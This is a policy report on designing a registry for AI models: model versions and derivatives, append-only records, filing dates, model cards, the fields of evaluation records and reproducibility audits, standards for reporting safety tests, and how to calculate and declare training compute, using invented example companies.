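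Deciding when several versions can share a record is harder. McKernon and colleagues took their idea of model families from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose. Medicines that deliver the ingredient in a different way need separate registrations. Model versions within the 20% margin on size, compute and data are treated like medicines that differ only in dose. McKernon and colleagues wanted to add a similar margin for dangerous capabilities once good enough tests existed. A version that scored 20% higher on a relevant test, or reached a set score, would then need a complete filing.

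In the meantime, a registry can apply a simpler test and create a new card only when an update makes a statement on the shared card false. For example, version 1.1 needs its own card if it also writes French, because the shared list of languages would be wrong. If the card is still accurate, the two versions can share it, but each needs its own test results.

When a second company modifies the model, the Code of Practice limits that company's documentation to the modification. Tarn then does not have to guess at Halden's training data, but readers of Tarn's entry depend on Halden's being complete. The template from Chae and colleagues is stricter about safety. It lets the developer of a derivative refer to the base model's card but not copy it word for word, and it requires the developer to repeat the safety tests after significant changes, because safety properties do not automatically carry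 over. The two approaches are compatible if Tarn's entry links to Halden's for the model's origin and gives Tarn's own account of how the derivative behaves.

### Adding records instead of overwriting them

According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), developers rarely revise their documentation when a model changes. A registry should encourage updated documentation without letting developers edit the old card. A company that bought Model A in April relied on the card as it stood then, and a researcher's published totals depend on the figures she downloaded.

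Batzner and colleagues do not alter a record once they have accepted it. To correct an error, a contributor files a new record, and the old one stays, with a pointer to its replacement. If someone files a record by mistake or from faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and briefly explain why, but do not delete it. They can also mark a record as disputed and link to the discussion, without ruling on which of two sound test runs is right. This was still a proposal when they published it, since nobody had yet disputed a record. A government registry would probably face disputes sooner, because a mark against a record could cost a company sales.

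Adding a pointer to an old record edits that record. A stricter design puts the pointer only in the new record, and software works out the reverse link when it displays the old one. The registry's own staff could still alter the files unseen, so the registry can include in each record a hash of the record before it and publish the latest hash every day. Anyone who saved a published hash can then detect a later change to any earlier record. When staff have to remove text, for instance because it contains personal data, they should leave the identifier, the date and the reason for the removal.

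The European arrangement gives developers more control over the version history. Under the Code of Practice, the developer itself keeps old editions until ten years after the model went on the market, so it has to keep an edition replaced after nine years for only one more. When the Commission's AI Office requests information, it receives the most recent edition. The form has a document version number, though, so an official who receives edition 4 can tell that there are three earlier ones to ask for.

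### When something was true and when it was filed

Every record needs both the date from which its contents were true and the date on which someone filed it. The format that Batzner and colleagues designed has one field for when a test ran and another for when someone created the record, but requires only the second.

An invented case shows why both matter. Halden released version 1.0 on 10 March 2026 and filed its card the same day. On 20 April a retailer signed a contract to use the model for customer service. Halden later filed a second edition of the card that listed another weakness, which the model had had from the start.

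| Edition of card C-1 (invented) | Known weaknesses | True from | Filed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes up references when users ask for sources | 10 March 2026 | 10 March 2026 |
| 2 | Makes up references when users ask for sources; promises customers refunds that the company does not offer | 10 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 |

Halden dated the second edition correctly, because version 1.0 had been promising refunds since its release. But if the registry kept only the "true from" date and showed the latest edition, a reader in September would conclude that Halden had warned its customers on the day of release. The filing date shows that the warning came twelve weeks after release and six weeks after the retailer signed. The registry has to set the filing date from its own clock, because a developer who entered the date could backdate it.

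Neither date shows when Halden learned of the problem. It may have found out in late May and reported it at once, or it may have known in February. The registry could add a field for the date of discovery, but would usually have to rely on the developer's own account.

### What developers put in their cards

The card is the least uniform part of an entry. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the first large survey, is now mainly of historical interest because it examined the models on Hugging Face as of October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Of about 75,000 models, 32,111 had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About three quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Only 639 cards covered environmental impact, and in 542 of them a model-building tool appeared to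 have written the section automatically. This suggests that developers will give a registry far more information when their software can fill it in for them.

Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them (99.6%). Of the models, 85% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had safety information, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model. The safety figure is probably too high, because the team searched for keywords, including common ones such as "capabilities" and "availability". Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords a card contained, and the company that wrote the card mattered much more. Checking only whether a developer had filed a card would therefore give a registry almost no information.

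Cards that cover the same subjects are still difficult to compare because their section names differ. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 distinct section names across documents from five leading developers and 100 Hugging Face cards. Usage information appeared under 97 names, and even licence information appeared under eight.

### Turning a card into fields

Developers can enter some parts of a card as fixed values, such as dates, numbers or choices from a list, and have to write the rest in prose. The Commission's form has tick boxes for the types of input and the sources of training data, and a field for the number of parameters to at least two significant figures. Developers describe the model's architecture in prose in about 20 words, its intended uses in about 200 and the training process in about 400.

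Model A's card shows what suits each kind of field. "Writes and answers questions in English and German" can become a list of languages and a type of output without losing information. "Not for medical or legal advice" also fits a fixed list, and structure helps a good deal here. Halden excludes legal advice as a use of V-101, but Tarn made its contract program from V-101 and files legal work as an intended use. If both companies choose from the same list, a program can find the conflict and pass it to the staff, who can ask Tarn what it changed. With prose alone, somebody would have to read and compare both cards.

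The field for known weaknesses, however, needs to be free text. Nearly every developer of a language model could tick a box marked "makes things up", so it is more useful for a buyer to learn that Model A makes things up when users ask for sources. A fixed list also has no place for a fault that its designers did not foresee, and broad categories hide change. For instance, the Commission's form has a single box for models with 100 to 500 billion parameters, so a model that grew from 110 to 480 billion would stay in the same box.

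Tick boxes can also make a vague claim look precise. Chae and colleagues criticise cards that warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, but their own template includes the box "Avoids medical diagnosis without disclaimers". A tick there doesn't show how often the model gives a diagnosis without a disclaimer. The template works better where it leaves space for observed behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused. Some of its questions also include "not tested" as an answer. Every box in a registry should have this option, because an empty box could mean "no", "not tested" or that someone forgot to fill it in.

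Mamirov and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 core machine-readable fields in addition to the documents developers already write. That seems about right for a registry that also has space for comments beside each fixed value and attaches the full card.

The fields will change as models do. Batzner and colleagues keep each record valid under the version of the format in which the contributor submitted it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues support both the old and new versions for at least 90 days when a change would alter the meaning of an existing field. A registry should store the form's version number with every record. Otherwise, if a 2026 card has no answer about web browsing, a reader in 2029 could not tell whether the developer left the field blank or the form did not yet include it.

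## Recording evaluation results

Test results need more fields than anything else in an entry, because a score means little unless readers know how it was obtained. LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has two different published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. Batzner and colleagues explain that the testers used different harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and mark its answers. The model scored 63.7% with a harness called HELM and 48.8% with lm-eval-harness. A harness fixes the wording of each question, any sample questions that come before it, and what counts as an answer.

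IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that researchers at Hugging Face had to investigate at length before they found the cause, and that scores on nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 points. If a rival model scored 55% under HELM, a buyer who compared that with LLaMA's 48.8% would pick the model that does worse on the exam.

Every Eval Ever, a format by Batzner and colleagues, uses five blocks to record the circumstances of each evaluation run. By May 2026 its public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

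### The five blocks

The source block records who ran the test and whether they are the model's developer, an independent party or the record's contributor. It also distinguishes test runs from results that a contributor copied from a paper or a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. A copied result can only be as detailed as the page it came from. The record also names the harness and its version, so anyone comparing the two LLaMA records can see why they differ.

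The model block gives the model's exact name and how the tester reached it, either through a company's online service or with software on the tester's own computers. Batzner and colleagues saw how much this can matter when they reran three older models on fourteen of HELM's tests. On a test of reasoning in plain English, HELM's official records gave Pythia-6.9B a zero, while the rerun gave it a low score above zero. HELM's recipe ends each answer at the first line break. In the official run, which apparently used the online service Together.ai, every answer began with a line break, so the software cut it down to nothing before marking it, and the zero did not measure the model's reasoning.

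The settings block records how the model generated its answers, including the maximum answer length, the number of attempts and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely next token, so repeated runs should nearly match. One HELM test of factual knowledge uses a temperature of 1 and takes five answers per question. On that test, about 92% of individual scores were the same in the official records and the rerun. A reader who did not know the temperature might think the other 8% differed because of a mistake.

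The results block holds the score and the definition of the metric, including its type, its range and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxic replies and poor if it measures programming tasks solved. The metric's name alone is not enough because testers can calculate the same metric differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Some testers calculate it as e^(*L* / number of tokens) and others as e^(*L* / number of words), where *L* is the total prediction error over the text. For Llama-2-7B, the same *L* gives 5.47 by the first formula and 8.79 by the second.

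The last block, which is optional, is a separate file with each question, the model's answer, the correct answer and the mark. For agents, which use tools over many steps, it can include every tool call. This file can show whether two runs used the same questions. In one of the reruns, the model had to judge whether the two products in a pair were the same item. HELM's official records and the rerun each contained 1,000 pairs, numbered in the same way, but no pair appeared in both sets. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order before HELM drew its sample. Batzner and colleagues noticed because they matched questions by a hash of their contents instead of by number. A registry may want to keep such files confidential, since published questions can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

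### A record for Model A

This invented record describes Halden Labs' chemistry test. It uses field names from the Every Eval Ever format, with values in plain language.

| Block | Field | Value (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `source_metadata` | Halden Labs; first party; an actual test run |
| Source | `eval_library` | Halden's own harness, version 3.2 |
| Source | `evaluation_timestamp` | 20 February 2026 |
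| Source | `retrieved_timestamp` | 10 March 2026, when Halden created the record |
| Model | `model_info` | Model A, version 1.0 (V-101), on Halden's own computers, with the name and version of the software that ran it |
| Settings | `generation_config` | At most 1,024 tokens per answer; one attempt; no web search; temperature absent |
| Results | `source_data` | 500 school-level chemistry questions, private |
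| Results | `metric_config` | Share of correct answers, from 0 to 1; higher is better |
| Results | `score_details` | 0.82, with a standard error of 0.017 |
| Items | `detailed_evaluation_results` | A file of 500 questions, answers and marks, with its hash |

The standard error of an 82% score on 500 questions is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points. Another 500 questions of the same kind would usually give a score within five points of 82%. The 71% that an independent laboratory found in May is too far below 82% to be due to chance, so the registry's staff should look for a difference in the settings, the harness or the weights.

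### Blank fields and conflicting results

Halden's record doesn't include the temperature because nobody wrote it down. Every Eval Ever's rule is to omit an unknown setting and mark it as missing rather than substitute a default. If the registry's software filled in zero, and the laboratory also used zero in May, staff would wrongly rule out temperature as the cause of the 11-point gap.

The format has few compulsory fields, so that it can include results that testers published before it existed. Those results often lack details about how the tests were run. Batzner and colleagues identified 31 reporting formats among their sources and measured how often each one filled in each field. Averaged across the formats, the temperature and the maximum answer length were present 23% of the time, and the platform that ran the model 27% of the time. Across individual results, the platform is missing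 or unknown in 98% of cases, partly because a few large sources rarely include it. About 71% of the results come from one website, alphaXiv, which is built around research papers. Requiring every setting would have excluded nearly all of this material.

A blank field in an evaluation record, like one on a model card, can have several causes. Batzner and colleagues collect other people's results, so they often cannot find out why a field is blank. A registry that takes filings directly from testers can require them to enter a value or choose "not recorded" or "withheld".

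Every Eval Ever also keeps conflicting results. Each run gets its own random identifier, because two runs with the same listed settings may differ in something unlisted. Both LLaMA scores are therefore valid records. But anyone who counts or averages results has to remove the duplicates first, and two analysts may do this differently.

### Tracing a score to its evidence

In Evaluation Cards, Reuel, Chim and colleagues add descriptions of the benchmarks to the Every Eval Ever collection and place each score on a path with five levels:

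- family, a group of related benchmarks, such as those derived from MATH, a set of mathematics problems;
- composite, a named collection that reports several benchmarks together, which not every benchmark belongs to;
- benchmark, one test with its own questions and scoring method, such as MATH-500;
- split, a part of the benchmark, such as algebra;
- metric, the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

Paths are useful because an average can hide a weakness. If Model A correctly answered 270 of 300 questions on inorganic chemistry and 140 of 200 on organic chemistry, its overall score of 82% would combine scores of 90% and 70%. Sorting benchmarks into levels can be difficult, though, because sources classify them differently. Reuel, Chim and colleagues give MMLU-Pro as an example of a benchmark, while the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, a guide from the group behind the project, gives it as an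 example of a composite. A registry should publish its own list of benchmarks and their levels so that filers do not have to decide.

Evaluation Cards then attaches four signals to the evidence. The reproducibility signal shows whether a record contains the minimum that an outsider needs to repeat the test. For a result *r*, the calculation is:

missing(*r*) = required fields for *r* that are not filled in

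flag(*r*) = 1 if missing(*r*) contains at least one field, and 0 otherwise

The required fields for an ordinary test are the temperature and the maximum answer length. An agent test also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Model A's chemistry record has the maximum answer length but not the temperature, so its flag is 1 and the reader sees "temperature" listed as missing.

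An ordinary result can meet this standard without its prompts or harness, so both LLaMA scores could pass and the reader would still not know why they differ. On the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* now lists more details that developers should disclose to improve this signal, including the harness and its version, the test set, the number of attempts and the model's reasoning budget.

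The completeness signal is the share of 28 fields that a benchmark's documentation fills in, and it does not measure the quality of the benchmark. The provenance signal shows whether a result is first-party or third-party and lists risks associated with the benchmark. The comparability signal flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters. That threshold does not depend on the size of the test, so three changed answers trigger the flag on a 50-question test (a six-point gap), but 200 changed answers do not trigger it on a 5,000-question test (a four-point gap).

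The site's detailed view shows every reported score, but its summary view shows the median when a model has several. For the two LLaMA scores, the median is 56.25%, which no tester obtained. A registry's summary page would be better if it showed the range and linked to the records.

### What the audit found

Reuel, Chim and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results formed 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric path, and 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required setting. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No combination from tests of agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

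The audit also compared developers with outsiders on the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. Developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields and outsiders 16.6%. Outsiders left most fields blank too, but registry designers have little reason to assume that developers will volunteer the settings just because they have the best access to them.

These figures cover only what reached the collection, and testers may have published more. A developer might give the temperature in an appendix that the collecting software never reads. Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that any platform drawing on the same sources would show the same gaps, but a registry that asked developers directly would have a better source. The completeness figure has a similar weakness. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Among the benchmarks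 with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a matching automatically written description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description, so the median is low mostly because the software that writes the descriptions had not been used on the others.

Disagreement between testers is hard to find because usually only one party tests a given model on a given benchmark. In one collection of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 181 groups may not be typical, since people tend to retest prominent models, and a gap does not show which tester was wrong.

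### What safety tests need as well

The fields described so far would be enough for a buyer who wants to know how well Model A answers chemistry questions. Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find out what a determined person could get the model to do, so a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, refined after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

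STREAM requires a report to state whether the tested version is identical to the released one. If it isn't, the developer should estimate how much the two versions' abilities differ, because earlier versions are often less capable. A product name alone is not enough to identify the version tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, released while OpenAI's coding product, Codex, still ran the July version, so a safety record that named only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have referred to either.

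The report must also list the safeguards that were active, such as training to refuse dangerous requests or an answer filter, and any attempts to bypass them. A model that refuses half the questions will score low, but anyone who gets past the refusals will have a more capable model than the record suggests. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. Neither result is enough alone, because removing safeguards can damage a model. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two such tests.

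Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, includes trying different prompts, adding tools, fine-tuning the model for the task and taking the best of several answers. STREAM requires a list of these methods and, for full credit, the limits on time and tokens. In its made-up example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra supporting software, higher limits and the best of five answers.

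The developer must then state what result would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk, and whether it committed to this in advance. Otherwise it can call any score acceptable after seeing it. STREAM also covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. The table shows how Halden might answer for an invented test of 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures.

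| Question | Halden's answer for Model A (invented) |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test? | The weights of 20 February; Halden fine-tuned them once more before release |
| Were safeguards on? | Halden tested the model as trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a copy without that training |
| How hard did you try? | Two people for three weeks; best of five answers per question |
| What limits did the model have? | 8,000 tokens and 60 seconds per answer |
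| What was the result? | 41% without safeguards, 22% with them |
| What result would have caused concern? | 60% or more without safeguards, the average for chemistry students; Halden gave this figure to an outside body on 2 February |
| How long did the safety team have? | 12 days, from 26 February to release on 10 March |

The first answer discloses the fine-tuning that Halden's chemistry record leaves out. The fifth shows why the safeguards matter, since a record that gave only the 22% figure would make the model look about half as capable.

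*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report and seven were not even partly met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the result that would have changed its conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. They also found that many reports include some basic information about elicitation, which suggests that the 0.0% in the Evaluation Cards audit understates what developers publish.

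Readers can miss a difference between models when a report doesn't explain how the test format might affect scores. In one case, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about problems in virology experiments. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may no longer have distinguished the two models. OpenAI stated which version it used, but not how that choice might affect the result.

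Some details of a safety test could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave these out of the public report if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, that vouches for them.

### Permissive and strict formats

Permissive formats collect far more results. Every Eval Ever holds about 230,000, and few would have qualified if every record had to include the temperature. Reuel, Chim and colleagues add that long forms repeat work evaluators have already done for model cards, and that developers have rarely adopted them. Evaluation Cards therefore shows readers what information is missing and lets them judge, without giving grades or setting a pass mark.

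But a developer loses very little by leaving a field blank under this approach. Under a strict format, omissions count against the developer. Strict formats can still be short. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also replaced vague questions, such as how the developer built the test, with specific ones, such as what experience the question-writers had, because vague questions tend to get vague answers. However, a strict format improves only the reporting, and they acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed. Strictness may also discourage developers from filing, or they could respond by reporting fewer tests.

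Developers of covered models should have to answer every question about their own safety tests, even if the answer is "not recorded". Outside testers have no such duty, so the registry should accept whatever they can supply, in the same format so that their results can be compared with the developer's. For ordinary capability tests, the registry should require at least six fields: a hash of the tested weights, the service or software that ran them, the harness and its version, the generation settings, the definition of the metric and a hash of the questions. Together, these fields would have exposed the extra fine-tuning of Model A and explained the conflicting scores for LLaMA, Pythia and Llama-2-7B.

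## Declaring training compute

Registries ask for compute mainly because developers can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives two more reasons. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without learning how the developer built the model. Compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold mostly affects well-funded firms.

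Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Among 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next word. But compute does not reliably predict how well a model will perform a particular task. In one experiment they cite, a small model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% of the original compute. A declaration of training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do better by using more of it on each answer. A registry can use compute to decide which models to examine first, but a larger figure does not prove that a model is more capable or more dangerous.

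### Calculating from the chips or from the model

The hardware method starts from the machines:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. If a developer uses different numbers of chips at different times, it calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results.

The architecture method starts from the model and its training data:

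compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes about four.

The table applies both methods to the invented models. Tarn's earlier figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for Model B was rounded to one digit.

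| | Model A, Halden Labs (invented) | Model B, Tarn Systems (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Time | 60 days, or 5.2 × 10^6 seconds | 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds |
| Peak speed per chip, in FLOP per second | 2 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% |
| **Compute by hardware** | **2.1 × 10^26** | **2.7 × 10^25** |
| Parameters in use | 1.6 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^11 |
| Training tokens | 2.1 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
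| **Compute by architecture** | **2.0 × 10^26** | **2.6 × 10^25** |

For Model B, the architecture method gives 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.1 × 10^13, or about 2.6 × 10^25. The two methods rarely agree this closely. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 real models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both results and use the geometric mean to decide whether a model is above a threshold, though an annex to the study gives the harmonic mean instead. Averaging seems unwise when one of the two figures may be wrong. A registry should collect both and ask the developer to explain any large gap.

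### When each method misleads

The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. If Tarn had guessed 50% instead of measuring 35%, it would have declared 3.9 × 10^25.

A chip's peak speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Halving the number of bits, for example from 16 to 8, roughly doubles the operations per second. Suppose Tarn trained in 8-bit arithmetic and measured its 35% against the 8-bit peak, but calculated its total from the 16-bit speed on the data sheet. It would then declare about half the compute it used.

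The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This is reasonable for common formats, since Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Equal counting may work less well for designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with operations on one-bit numbers that use far less energy. Erben and colleagues estimate from energy use that the 6 in the architecture formula would fall to about 0.16 for such a model. New York's threshold covers integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid it just by switching to integer arithmetic.

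Chip records include everything that ran on the chips, such as tests of the model, and omit any work done on another company's computers. The architecture method can separate these activities, but it also has problems.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the compute formula should include only the parameters in use. If Model B had 4 × 10^11 parameters but used only 5 × 10^10 for each token, the correct result would be 3.3 × 10^24. Including all the parameters would make the result eight times too high and wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

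Developers can also undercount tokens when they train a model on the same data more than once. The guidelines describe an anonymised model with 2.6 billion parameters, whose developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. This amounts to about 10^13 training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the data only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

The formula also ignores some of the computation that relates tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. This omission makes little difference for most models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed calculation.

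### What to count

Two developers using the same formula can declare different totals if they disagree about which work was part of training. Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which counts an operation if it updates the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on that model's state at the time.

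| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Count | Count |
| Experiments that taught only the staff something | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded data | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Building a model from several existing ones | Add up the compute behind all of them | Depends on how the developer combines them |

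An abandoned run doesn't count toward the total if the developer discards the weights and keeps only the lessons. If the developer restarts from weights saved on day 20, the first 20 days count. The hardware method will include the days of discarded training unless someone subtracts them.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces what worked. The attempts can take far more compute than the learning. Erben and colleagues, who would count the attempts, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each practice move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the attempts would remove more than 99% of the compute. The guidelines do not mention the attempts by name, but their general rule seems to cover them. Developers may leave out the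 compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts.

For distillation, the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the parent. A small model can therefore have a low declared figure and still perform almost as well as a much larger parent. A registry with the "learned from" field suggested earlier could at least direct readers to the parent's figure.

The rules diverge most when a developer combines existing models. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They suggest declaring only the largest contribution, 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The guidelines require the sum, 10^26 FLOP.

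A single rule about synthetic data can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Tarn trains a smaller model with 10^11 parameters on 1.3 × 10^13 tokens, using 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Tarn also uses Model B to generate 4 × 10^12 tokens of practice text, and trains the smaller model on the best tenth. Generating the text needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12, or 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected tenth takes another 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

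| What Tarn counts (invented) | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, as Erben and colleagues suggest | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Training, and writing the tenth that Tarn used | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Training, and writing all the text, as the European Commission requires | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

If Tarn published the practice text, the Commission would no longer expect it to count the compute used to generate that text, and the total would drop back to 8.0 × 10^24. The guidelines make this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That makes sense for a developer that downloads the text, but Tarn knows exactly how much compute its own model used to write it.

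Erben and colleagues leave out reusable synthetic data for a different reason. They think a company that generates its own data should not have to declare more compute than a company that buys the same data. But they note that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The European Commission's FAQ confirms that developers must count it when the data is private.

### The thresholds and later fine-tuning

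The European threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, while New York and California use 10^26. The European guidelines also generally treat a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the 10^25 threshold to 10^26 because they expected the lower figure to cover too many older models for regulators to examine properly. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so regulators could hardly have used them to plan staffing. They also pointed out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while limited staff is a reason to raise it. The Commission does not seem to have revised its guidelines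 in 2026, and in April its FAQ still gave both thresholds and the same counting rules.

Under both European and New York rules, a developer's later work on its own model adds to the model's total training compute. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large training run as a single model, so Halden's fine-tuning for version 1.1 adds to Model A's compute even though the registry gives the version its own identifier. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 can pass 10^25 months after release, so its developer has to keep counting. According to a summary by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer to the original run.

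A registry should record compute for each training run and calculate the total for a version by following its "made from" links. The total for version 1.1 would be the compute of run T-1 plus that of run T-2.

The rules differ when another company does the fine-tuning, as Tarn did when it made Tarn Contracts from Model A. Under the guidelines, Tarn generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Model A, that threshold is a third of 2.1 × 10^26, or 7 × 10^25, which is more than twice what Tarn used for all of Model B.

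If Tarn does not know Halden's figure and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. A modification of 5 × 10^24 would then make Tarn the provider, though it would not if Tarn knew the figure. The *Model Documentation Form* makes it more likely that Tarn won't know, because it reserves the compute figure for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. A registry could solve the problem by showing each licensee the figure for the model it licenses.

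Tarn used far fewer than 10^26 operations for its fine-tuning, so it does not seem to be a frontier developer under New York law. But the definition of a frontier model also includes compute from the original training run, and the law isn't entirely clear on whether Halden's run counts towards Tarn's total.

### The accuracy that officials require

The guidelines let developers use either method, or any other, as long as they believe the true value is within 30% of the figure they report. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. For Model B, a 30% margin covers 1.9 to 3.5 × 10^25. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

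Developers must estimate the compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notice period starts on the date of the estimate, so Halden's deadline for Model A depended on that date and not on the third day of training. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and describe the method, including any approximations. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must monitor its compute during training and afterwards.

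The *Model Documentation Form* also asks for training compute to two significant digits, but only for the AI Office. National authorities get the order of magnitude, so 2.7 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 can look the same to them. The AI Office can also ask for the number of days training took and the number of chip-days for each type of chip. For Model A, 50,000 chips running for 60 days makes 3 million chip-days. Officials also need the utilisation to convert this into FLOP, and the form has no separate field for it.

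The form has fields for the total number of parameters and the amount of training data. These can differ from the numbers needed for the architecture formula, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time and the developer may have used the data more than once. A registry should ask for the number of parameters used at a time and the number of tokens processed, including repeats.

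A compute figure given to two significant digits looks more precise than a 30% margin of error allows. A declaration should therefore give a range as well as a figure. The range is most useful when it includes a threshold.

### The fields of a usable declaration

The table shows a fuller version of Halden's declaration for Model A.

| Field | Halden's entry for version 1.0 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Figure | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP; the planned figure, filed on 14 November 2025, was 2.0 × 10^26 |
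| Range | 1.8 to 2.3 × 10^26, because average utilisation was between 35% and 45% |
| Method | Hardware; a check by architecture gave 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Inputs | The six inputs for Model A in the earlier table, with a note on how Halden measured each one |
| Counted | Main run; fine-tuning, 3 × 10^24 |
| Left out | An abandoned four-day run, 1.4 × 10^25; tests of the model; training of a reward model, 2 × 10^23 |
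| Hardware | Type of chip, number format, and the owner and location of the data centre |
| Dates | Main run from 5 December 2025 to 2 February 2026; fine-tuning from 3 to 25 February |
| Responsible person | Name, job title and contact details of the head of training, who signed on 9 March 2026 |

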